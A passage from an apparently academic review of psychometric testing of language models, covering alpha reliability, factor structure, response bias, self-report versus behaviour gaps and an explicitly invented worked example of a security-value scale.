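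GPT-4 Turbo's answers varied too little for factor analysis, which left GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. On the HEXACO-60, the confirmatory factor model failed for both. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the software estimated correlations between factors that were greater than 1, which is impossible, and for GPT-4 it found no solution. The same factor model fitted people's answers only moderately well, but its estimates were interpretable.

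The team then ran an exploratory factor analysis. In the human data, most items grouped by trait, with a few exceptions and one extra factor. In both GPT models, the first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items, so the direction of an item seemed to matter more than its content. GPT-4 did have two small factors made up of a few related items, on honesty-humility and emotionality. To check whether their random temperatures had disrupted the structure, the researchers collected 401 more responses from each model at each of ten fixed temperatures. They found no sensible structure there either.

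Average scores did not show this problem. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored higher than people on sadistic cruelty, which a reader might have taken as a safety problem. But its runs that scored higher on the dark traits also scored higher on honesty-humility, with correlations of about .40. In people, these correlations ranged from −.33 to −.57. For GPT-4 they were also negative, between −.22 and −.24, so a researcher who checked only these correlations would have decided that the tests were valid for GPT-4, even though the factor models had failed.

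Peereboom and colleagues conclude that the tests don't measure similar traits in models and people, and that the traits may not exist in models. Their data don't support the broader claim that nothing systematic lay behind the answers. On the dark-trait scale, the models' answers failed a check on whether common factors could explain the correlations, and the team took this to mean that there was no latent factor. But the items correlated with each other, and at least one was 90 per cent predictable from the rest, which would not happen if the answers were random. The prompt listed the items together, so the pattern may have arisen because earlier answers influenced later ones.

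The study also assumes that a model is a population and that each run is a different member. Peereboom and colleagues accept that this may be wrong. But they argue that even if a model is more like one individual, the correlations between honesty-humility and the dark traits should still have the direction theory predicts.

That last step doesn't follow, because the theory is about differences between people. It predicts that someone who is more honest than others will also be less cruel, but not how one person's answers will vary if she takes the test 400 times. Research on people has found that differences between them can be structured quite differently from changes within one person. GPT-3.5 Turbo's positive correlations show that its runs don't differ from each other as people do, but not whether GPT-3.5 Turbo, as a single respondent, is more or less honest than some other model.

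### One dimension across 45 questionnaires

Finding out what models differ in requires comparing many of them. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on personality, values, emotions, ways of thinking and well-being, with one item per request. They ran a factor analysis on each questionnaire (or a principal component analysis, where there were too few models) and used the first factor, rather than the published scoring key, to give each model one score. They then ran a principal component analysis on the resulting table of 50 models by 45 scores.

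The first component accounted for 47.1 per cent of the variance in the table, and the second for 12.0 per cent. If the 45 scores had been unrelated, the largest component would have accounted for about 8 per cent by chance. Of the 45 scores, 32 had correlations with the first component above .50 or below −.50, including those for empathy, mindfulness and the HEXACO inventory. Models from the same company could be far apart. On a scale that ran from about −10 to 8, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −7.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.5.

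The researchers named this component the "Pinocchio dimension" because it seems to reflect how readily a model claims to have experiences. Part of their evidence comes from a second round in which they told the models to answer as a typical human. If models disagree about an item on inner speech, for example, because only some of them claim to have it, they should disagree less when describing somebody else. For each item, the team divided the variance of the models' answers under the neutral prompt by the variance under the human prompt. They then averaged each model's neutral answers, giving more weight to items with a higher ratio. This average correlated at .86 with the first component.

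This correlation is less impressive than it seems. Both scores come from the same neutral answers, so some overlap is inevitable. All the weights were also positive, so a model that rated everything highly would have a high average whether or not the items concerned experiences. Response bias of the kind Meyer and colleagues found could therefore contribute to the correlation.

Better evidence comes from human ratings of the items' content. Three psychology students who didn't know the hypothesis rated 300 items on six properties, and the analysis could use 289 of them. Models with higher scores on the component tended to agree more with items about inner life and less with items that make the respondent look good. In a regression with all six properties, the standardised coefficient was .23 for inner life and −.41 for social desirability. A uniform habit of agreeing would not depend on content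 in this way. But the six properties together explained only 22 per cent of the variation in how strongly items correlated with the component, so most of what it reflects is still unknown. The name "Pinocchio" is also slightly misleading, because social desirability had the larger coefficient.

The study is nevertheless strong evidence against the sweeping claim, because models differ in something that affects their answers to questionnaires on very different subjects. Plisiecki and colleagues suggest that the cause may be post-training, since developers want models that are agreeable but don't pretend to be human. But they doubt that anyone aimed for this result, because models from the same company differ greatly. A model's claim to have experiences is not evidence that it has them.

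The study provides less evidence about whether human traits are absent. The HEXACO inventory has six dimensions, and keeping only one score per questionnaire discards most of what distinguishes them. Models could differ in honesty-humility and the analysis might not show it. The 47.1 per cent is a share of the variance in these summary scores, and the share in the answers themselves may be much smaller.

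A dimension like this could push alpha in either direction. If every item on a scale describes an inner state, models that claim experiences will rate all of them higher, and alpha could exceed .7 even if the intended trait is absent. Lin describes a related problem, "factorial collapse", in which a tendency to give socially desirable answers merges several traits into one general factor and inflates alpha. On a scale that combines inner states with admirable behaviour, the same dimension that separates models by whether they claim experiences would raise some ratings and lower others, so alpha would fall. A low alpha on a human scale can therefore come from answers that are highly systematic but vary along a different dimension from the one the scoring key is meant to measure.

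### Self-description and behaviour

If human traits are the wrong ones to measure in models, researchers could write scales for the ways models do differ. Juan Manuel Contreras, an independent researcher, did this in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. He wrote 300 items about tendencies such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. He had 25 models from 17 developers answer each item 30 times, each time in a new conversation. Factor analysis of 240 of the items produced five scales of 10 to 29 items each.

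The lowest alpha was .93, for the ten-item boldness scale. This implies a mean correlation of about .57 between its items, so the scale's length doesn't explain the high alpha. The same five factors emerged when he divided the runs into two halves, though both halves came from the same 25 models.

To check the scales against behaviour, Contreras collected 2,500 responses to 20 everyday prompts. Three language models rated all the responses for the same five qualities, and 151 people rated 300 of them. The table shows correlations across the 25 models.

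| Scale | Items | Alpha | Self-description with human ratings | Human ratings with AI ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 29 | .97 | .18 | .59 |
| Deference | 26 | .97 | −.10 | .25 |
| Guardedness | 16 | .94 | −.14 | .63 |
| Boldness | 10 | .93 | .10 | .55 |
| Verbosity | 19 | .94 | .40 | .53 |

The mean correlation between self-description and human ratings was .09, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −.07 to .18. Error in the human ratings limited how high the correlations could be, but the limits were between .55 and .78, well above most of the results. Only the correlation for verbosity came reasonably close to these limits, and even models that described themselves as wordy hardly wrote longer responses, since the self-description score correlated only .12 with word count.

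Guardedness is the most revealing case. Human and AI raters largely agreed on which models were guarded, so the models must have differed in how guardedly they behaved, but their self-descriptions did not reflect these differences. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while human raters placed it slightly above average. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as a little less guarded than average, and human raters placed it well above.

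These results only partly support the argument about constructs. They contradict the sweeping claim, since the models differed stably in behaviour and equally stably in how they described themselves. But the two kinds of difference were mostly unrelated, so an alpha of .94 for guardedness reflected something real about the models' self-descriptions and almost nothing about how guarded they were. Contreras wrote the items for language models, so a human vocabulary of traits can't explain the gap.

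But his sample is small, and he calculates that it would take about 50 models to detect a true correlation of .40 reliably. The question format may also explain part of the gap. When he replaced the rating scales with short scenarios on the same themes, each with four possible actions, the models' order was almost unrelated to their order on the scales (average correlation −.07). This suggests that the scales capture how a model answers rating questions, which may not reflect how it describes itself in general.

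Jung and colleagues found a similar gap when they compared their 17 models' scores for sexism, racism and morality with how the models handled practical tasks. The models wrote reference letters for male and female candidates, recommended neighbourhoods to Black and white people moving to American cities, and gave advice on moral dilemmas.

The questionnaire scores correlated with each other much as they do in people. Models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores (.47), and models that rated fairness as more important tended to have lower hostile sexism scores (−.37). Psychologists would normally count such correlations as evidence of validity. But the scores' correlations with behaviour were weakly positive at best, and they were negative for sexism and racism. Models that wrote more biased letters and recommendations tended to have less prejudiced scores. Gemini 2.5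 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score, but its letters for women emphasised their warmth and generosity, a style that can harm women's chances of being hired.

Socially desirable answering would explain both findings. A model that has learned which opinions are acceptable will reject both sexist and racist statements and endorse fairness, which produces the expected correlations between tests. It may not apply the same caution when writing a letter, where the request doesn't mention prejudice. Jung and colleagues similarly suggest that direct questions on sensitive subjects trigger safeguards that subtler tasks don't. With 17 models, a correlation of .47 is also compatible with a true value near 0.

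The behavioural tests also have weaknesses. They used only one task for each construct, and a warm letter about a woman may reflect the conventions of reference letters rather than anything like a sexist attitude. The mismatch therefore doesn't prove that models have no such attitudes, but it does show that a questionnaire score is a poor guide to how a model will treat people, which is what most users of the score want to know.

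### When the test fails but a disposition exists

Defenders of model dispositions can reply that the failure of a human test doesn't show that there is nothing to measure. The guardedness results support them, since observers largely agreed on which of the 25 models were more cautious, although the models' own answers did not reflect that ranking. If Contreras had collected only questionnaire data and the alpha had been .10, someone might have wrongly concluded that models have no such disposition.

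The reply is easy to abuse, though. Someone who answers every failed test by saying that the disposition is real and the test was unsuitable takes as little risk as the researchers whom Sühr and colleagues criticise. Anyone who gives this reply should name the disposition and have evidence for it from outside the questionnaire. Agreement about caution is evidence that models are disposed to be cautious, but not that they are agreeable or value tradition.

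Ye and colleagues (2025) scored values from free text rather than from ratings and reported that Schwartz's structure reappeared, with compatible values close together and conflicting ones apart. This would be hard to explain by response bias, because free text has no rating scale with a high end to favour, and a habit of agreeing would raise all the values together instead of setting some against others.

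But the structure could come from language rather than from values. People who write in favour of tradition often write in favour of conformity too, so a model that has learned to write as people do will tend to mention them together. If a language model also scores the text, it may give any passage about tradition a high score for conformity, and the circle would then partly reflect the scorer's own associations. Using different human raters for each value would remove the scoring problem, but the model that wrote the text would still tend to mention the two values together.

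A correct circle also doesn't imply that any particular model has stable priorities, because it only shows which values go together. Those values could go together in every text even if each text favoured a different part of the circle. A model that wrote as a traditionalist in one text and as a hedonist in the next would reproduce Schwartz's structure very well. To show that a model has stable priorities, a researcher would have to find the same ones in many of its texts. Song and colleagues looked for something like this in the probabilities that models assigned to everyday replies, and found no more consistency than chance would produce. Free text is therefore much stronger evidence that models have learned how human values relate to each other than that they hold some of those values.

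### Coherent choices

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), who made GPT-4o choose between saving lives in different countries, report that larger models have more coherent preferences. Preferences are coherent in the simplest sense if they contain no cycles, so a model that prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. If this holds for every set of three options, a researcher can rank all the options from most to least preferred.

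Coherent choices over many options are unlikely to arise by chance. With three options there are three pairs and eight possible patterns of choice, two of which are cycles, so a model that chose at random would be incoherent a quarter of the time. With ten options there are 45 pairs, and random choices would fit a single order only about once in ten million attempts. Real choices are noisy, so researchers usually ask how well an order predicts them rather than whether it predicts every one. Still, a good fit over many options would be strong evidence that the choices aren't random.

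This kind of evidence has an advantage over alpha because it needs only one respondent. A single model that answers with perfect stability has an alpha that is 0 or undefined, but its choices can still be as coherent as any other respondent's. This also avoids the dispute over whether a model is an individual or a population. If Mazeika and colleagues are right, the sweeping claim is hard to maintain for large models, and the low reliability of small ones may be weak evidence about their successors.

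However, a model could produce a coherent ranking without having values in Schwartz's sense, as goals that guide behaviour across situations. It might rank the options by what most people would prefer, which it has learned from their writing, or by some irrelevant feature, such as how often they appear in its training data. To show that a model has such goals, a researcher would need to find that the same ranking predicts what the model does when it isn't choosing between descriptions. Contreras and Jung both found that questionnaire scores tend not to predict this behaviour.

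The choices also depended on the format, since GPT-4o expressed no preference between any two countries once Khan and colleagues gave it that option. Even a coherent ranking would not show whether forced choices reveal slight preferences or create them, because associations learned from a large body of text can produce an equally coherent ranking.

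## Which results would separate the three readings, and what could replace the threshold

A low alpha fits all three readings, so to choose between them a researcher has to change the test and see how the answers change. The table shows what each reading predicts for five such changes. The predictions are for a test where the respondents are short persona descriptions given to the same model, each item has a fresh context, and alpha is low to begin with. "No construct" means that the respondents don't differ in the trait the scale is named after, though they may differ in something else, such as response bias.

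| Test | Noise | Persona superposition | No construct | Readings that agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average many runs per respondent | Alpha rises | Alpha rises if the descriptions favour different characters | Alpha stays near 0, or rises if respondents differ in bias | Noise and persona |
| Ask all items in one chat | Alpha hardly changes | Alpha rises | Alpha rises if the model follows its earlier answers | Persona and no construct |
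| Fix one detailed persona and repeat | Answers vary as much as before | Answers vary less | Answers vary as much as before | Noise and no construct |
| Reverse half the items | Averaged scores keep their alpha | Alpha stays high within one chat | Alpha falls to 0 or below | Noise and persona |
| Predict behaviour in a new conversation | Averaged scores predict it | Scores predict it only if the same persona returns | Scores don't predict it | Persona and no construct, unless the persona is fixed |

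Averaging each respondent's answers over several runs raises alpha if noise was hiding real differences between respondents. It also raises alpha if each description fits many characters, because the typical character for "a soldier" may still differ from the typical one for "an artist". If the respondents don't differ in anything, alpha stays near 0 however many runs the researcher averages. But if they differ in response bias, averaging makes that bias clearer, and alpha rises even if there is no trait. A rise therefore rules out only the claim that the respondents don't differ systematically.

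Asking all the items in one chat instead of separate chats shouldn't affect alpha if the errors are independent. It raises alpha if a single character now answers them all, but also if the model merely stays consistent with its earlier answers.

The fixed-persona test gives the model a detailed description of one character and measures how much its answers to each item vary from run to run. If the variation came from the model changing characters between runs, the description should reduce it. The variation should stay as large as before if it came from plain noise or from the random answers of a model with nothing to measure. The character needs moderate views, because someone with extreme views answers near the end of the scale, where there is less room to vary.

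Reversing half the items cancels out response bias, as it did on Meyer and colleagues' balanced instruments. It preserves real differences in a trait, whether between stable respondents or between characters that last for a whole chat.

Researchers can test whether scores predict anything beyond the questionnaire by observing the model in a new conversation. If noise was the only problem, averaged scores should predict its behaviour there. If the model's persona changes between conversations, the scores may not predict its behaviour unless the researcher restores the original persona. They also won't predict it if there was no trait. Contreras found almost no link between models' self-descriptions and their behaviour, and noise in the answers cannot explain this because he averaged 30 runs per item. The result can also depend on who rates the behaviour. On his responsiveness scale, self-descriptions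 correlated at .53 with ratings by other language models but at only .18 with human ratings.

No single test separates all three readings. The most useful pair is fixing the persona and reversing half the items. Fixing the persona should reduce the variation only if personas were changing. Reversing half the items should sharply lower alpha only if there is no trait.

### An invented scale with an alpha of .45

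The following case is invented. A researcher gives one model a ten-item security scale, rated from 1 to 5, on which agreeing with any item means valuing security. She writes 200 short descriptions, such as "a 34-year-old nurse", and asks each item in a fresh context at temperature 1. Across the 200 respondents, each item has a variance of 1.19 and each pair of items has a covariance of .09. The item variances add up to 11.9 and the covariances contribute 90 × .09 = 8.1, so the total has a variance of 20 and

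α = 10/9 × 8.1/20 = .45

By the usual grades this is unacceptable, and many researchers would drop the scale.

She first runs every item 20 times for each description and averages the answers. Across runs, answers to the same item under the same description have a variance of 1.00, which averaging cuts to .05. Each item's variance falls to .24, the covariance between items stays at .09, and alpha rises to .86. Either noise or changing characters could have produced this rise.

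She then returns to single runs and asks all ten items in one chat. The covariance between items rises from .09 to .59, and alpha is .91. Independent noise would have left alpha at .45. Either a character or the model's earlier answers must be carrying over from item to item.

To find out which, she expands the nurse's description to two pages and runs it 200 times. With fresh contexts, the answers to an item now have a variance of .60 instead of 1.00, so changes of character had contributed about .40. In one chat, the items still have a covariance of .10 across runs. The character is the same every time, so this .10 must come from the influence of earlier answers. The .40 and the .10 together account for the jump of .50 in the previous test. If the nurse is typical, noise and persona superposition are both partly true, with noise explaining 60 per cent of the variance between runs and persona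 superposition 40 per cent.

Next, she rewrites five items so that agreeing with them means caring less about security. With fresh contexts and 20 runs, alpha falls from .86 to .52. We would expect this drop if only .03 of the original covariance of .09 came from the value and .06 from a tendency to choose high ratings. In one chat, alpha falls only from .91 to .84, because the characters the model improvises differ in how much they value security. The no-construct reading is therefore largely right about the short descriptions, which hardly differ in this value, but wrong about the improvised characters.

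Finally, she starts new conversations in which each respondent advises a friend on whether to leave a safe job, and human raters judge how cautious the advice is. For the short descriptions, the averaged scores on the balanced scale correlate with caution at .06, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −.08 to .20. Noise in the scores does not explain this low correlation, because a score with a reliability of .52 could reach a correlation of .72. When she repeats the test with 200 detailed descriptions that mention neither safety nor risk, the correlation is .40. The scale is therefore somewhat useful for predicting the advice of characters with detailed descriptions, but almost useless when the descriptions are short.

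Alpha for this one model has been .45, .86, .91, .52 and .84. No single value would have led her to that verdict. She has also learned nothing about what the model values without a persona, because it answered every time as a character.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

Peereboom and colleagues argued that validity should come before reliability. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) puts part of the work on validity before reliability and part after. The researcher first states what she wants to claim. If she only uses a model as a tool, for example to code interview transcripts, she just has to show that it codes them accurately and consistently. She needs more evidence to describe the model's own behavioural patterns, more still to use it as a stand-in for people, and the most to claim that it works like a human mind.

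For all claims beyond tool use, she redefines the construct for language models and checks that her items cover it. She then tests reliability by repeating runs, rewording prompts and measuring agreement between items. She examines the factor structure, correlations with other measures and the link to behaviour only after those tests.

Lin also proposes that the name of the result should, by default, describe the behaviour, as in "response-organization tendency". A name such as "conscientiousness-analogous response patterns" requires an argument that the pattern plays a similar role to the human trait. The plain human name is acceptable only if the researcher has shown that the measurement is equivalent in people and models. Most published personality profiles of language models would need new labels under this rule.

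The workflow makes the strong assumption, taken from Borsboom, that the attribute must exist and cause the scores, but the attribute can be a computational analog rather than the human trait. Lin prefers omega to alpha, sets no minimum for either, and warns that very high consistency may mean that the model is producing a coherent story about itself. In *From Prompts to Constructs*, which sets out the dual-validity framework, Lin notes that reliabilities of .70 to .90 are common benchmarks for people and calls for professional standards on thresholds for language models, without saying what those thresholds should be.

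For precision, the workflow suggests repeating the questionnaire until the 95 per cent confidence interval around the mean score is no wider than ±0.2 on a five-point scale. In the invented case, this would take 10 runs per short description if each item had a fresh context, and 53 if all the items shared one chat, because a change of character would then affect every answer in a run. Unlike alpha, this standard works for a single respondent, but it doesn't establish what the score means, since the 53 runs would give a precise average over many different nurses.

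### Splitting the variance

The researcher in the invented case needed several experiments to find out where the variance came from. Generalizability theory and crossed random-effects models can estimate many of these contributions at once, provided that every respondent answers every item, preferably several times. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff write the rating that model j gives to word i on repetition k as

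yᵢⱼₖ = μ + τᵢ + βⱼ + ιᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼₖ

Here μ is the overall mean, τᵢ is the word's effect shared across models, and βⱼ is the model's general tendency to rate high or low. ιᵢⱼ (iota) is the effect specific to that model and word, and εᵢⱼₖ is random error. Ten open models rated each word five times, and ιᵢⱼ accounted for 16.9 per cent of the variance on average.

Kriegmair and Wulff had no conventional cut-off for this share, so they worked out what chance would produce by simulating 100 datasets in which the models had no individual views and fitting the same equation to each. The estimated share stayed below 0.033 per cent. This is a better standard than a number taken from research on people, but with about 5.4 million ratings per dimension, even a trivial difference between models would exceed it. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the differences predict what models do elsewhere.

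Other cut-offs developed for human data need the same check against chance. Researchers often compare two factor structures with Tucker's congruence coefficient, which is 1 when the loadings have the same pattern. They treat values above .85 as a sign of similarity. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) reports that random factor solutions could pass .85 on samples of language model answers when the questionnaire had 17 items and three factors.

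A researcher can split the variance without assuming that a trait causes the answers, by treating the items as a sample from a domain. But the researcher still has to interpret each component. Kriegmair and Wulff regard a model's overall tendency to answer high or low as bias. On a value scale with no reversed items, that same component is the score, whether it reflects a value or a tendency to choose high numbers.

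The result also depends on what the researcher varies. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), two language models rewrote 1,000 complaints to suit 36 personas, and an automated system then estimated the probability of a monetary remedy, with the options in six orders. Persona effects that appeared with both rewriting models accounted for 1.6 per cent of the variance within complaints, while differences between the rewriting models accounted for 47 per cent. With a single rewriting model, researchers could not have separated the effect of a persona from the effect of how that model wrote it. Whatever the equation leaves out ends up in the error term, which is why *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (2026) warns against treating that term as pure noise.

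A low coefficient can come from the responses being marked rather than from the model marking them. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 marked responses against a list of yes-or-no criteria. The equivalent of alpha for such data was .5223 for Claude's verdicts, well below .7. It was .5231 for reference verdicts that contained no marking errors, so a perfect judge would have failed the threshold too.

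Researchers could also set a minimum of .70 for a generalizability coefficient. A coefficient of .70 would mean that 70 per cent of the variance in the scores comes from the differences they want to measure. The coefficient improves on alpha because researchers have to name those differences and decide which other influences count as error. The right minimum would still depend on the purpose of the measurement, as it did for Nunnally.

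### Balanced instruments

Meyer and colleagues recommend instruments with half the items reversed, or a measurement model that separates trait from bias. A natural minimum, based on their test, is that respondents' averages on the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items should correlate negatively before recoding. A stricter standard would be a correlation in the human range of −.69 to −.82. In the invented case, the short descriptions would fail both, with a correlation of +.25 over 20 runs. The characters improvised in one chat would meet the minimum, at −.38, but fall outside the human range.

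This standard assumes only that respondents differ in how they react to the items' content, so answers driven by a wish to look good would also meet it.

Value scales are harder to balance than personality scales. The reverse of "It is important to her to live in secure surroundings" could describe someone who is indifferent to security or someone who enjoys danger. Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the answer options on half the items instead, though nobody has tested this yet. A 6 would mean "very much like me" for some portraits and "not like me at all" for the rest. This would expose a preference for high numbers or for the last option, but not a habit of calling every portrait similar to oneself. Reversing the options on every item doesn't help, because the bias still affects all the answers in the same direction.

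### Tests built for language models

Sühr and colleagues want researchers to start again from the behaviour of AI systems. Researchers would propose traits that might explain this behaviour, write items for them, and estimate the items' loadings using a sample of models. They would then choose items using data held back from that analysis and check whether the scores predict behaviour. This approach assumes that models differ in some stable traits, which need not be human ones.

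Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues follow much of this programme in *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (2026). They found that the "Pinocchio dimension" from their group's earlier study of 45 questionnaires splits into two dimensions, and they wrote a 24-item scale for each. One scale covers distress, loss of control and risky ambitions, which developers usually train assistants to deny. The other covers warmth, absorption and meaning, which assistants tend to claim.

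The team prepared three versions of each scale: the original items, paraphrases, and new items on the same themes. Across 41 models, the alphas ranged from .82 to .94. Scores on different versions of the same scale correlated at .84 on average, compared with .27 between the two scales. Scores after eight months correlated with the earlier ones at .93. The .84 is better evidence than the alphas because the versions share no sentences, so the result can't depend on a particular wording.

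Response bias is still a concern, since only four of the 24 items on each scale are reversed. If bias and random error had equal variances, a scale with this mixture would have an alpha of .86 even if its items measured no trait. But the same bias would also make the two scales correlate strongly, and their correlation of .27 is too low for bias to be the main explanation.

The study also provides some evidence about causes. The researchers compared 67 open models before and after post-training, and scores on the warmth scale rose in 62 of them. They conclude that the two dimensions are products of how developers train language models, not fixed properties of the models, and may look different under other training methods. The scores also depend on what the researchers ask a model to describe. When they asked about the model's own functional equivalent of each state, the new ranking of the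 models correlated with the original one at only .60 for the distress scale and .43 for the warmth scale.

Plisiecki and colleagues use a test written for models but still apply the human standard, describing their alphas as reliability on a par with human instruments. *GenPT* (2026) instead measures reliability by comparing a model's results under ordinary conditions with its results after a change of context, such as a job application, a clinical setting or a long distracting text. It uses weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. This method doesn't require the model to have a trait or the items to correlate. However, kappa shares a weakness with alpha. If a model gives nearly the same answer to everything, chance agreement is already almost perfect, and kappa can be close to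 0 even though hardly any answers change between contexts.

These figures all concern the stability of test results. As with Contreras's scales, stable results may still predict little about behaviour, so a test written for models also needs a standard for prediction. One candidate is how well human scores predict the same kind of behaviour. For example, Serapio-García and colleagues cite a correlation of .38 between people's test scores and their writing. A scale for language models that reached this level in separate conversations, with human raters and without describing the trait in the prompt, would have better support than one with an alpha of .95.
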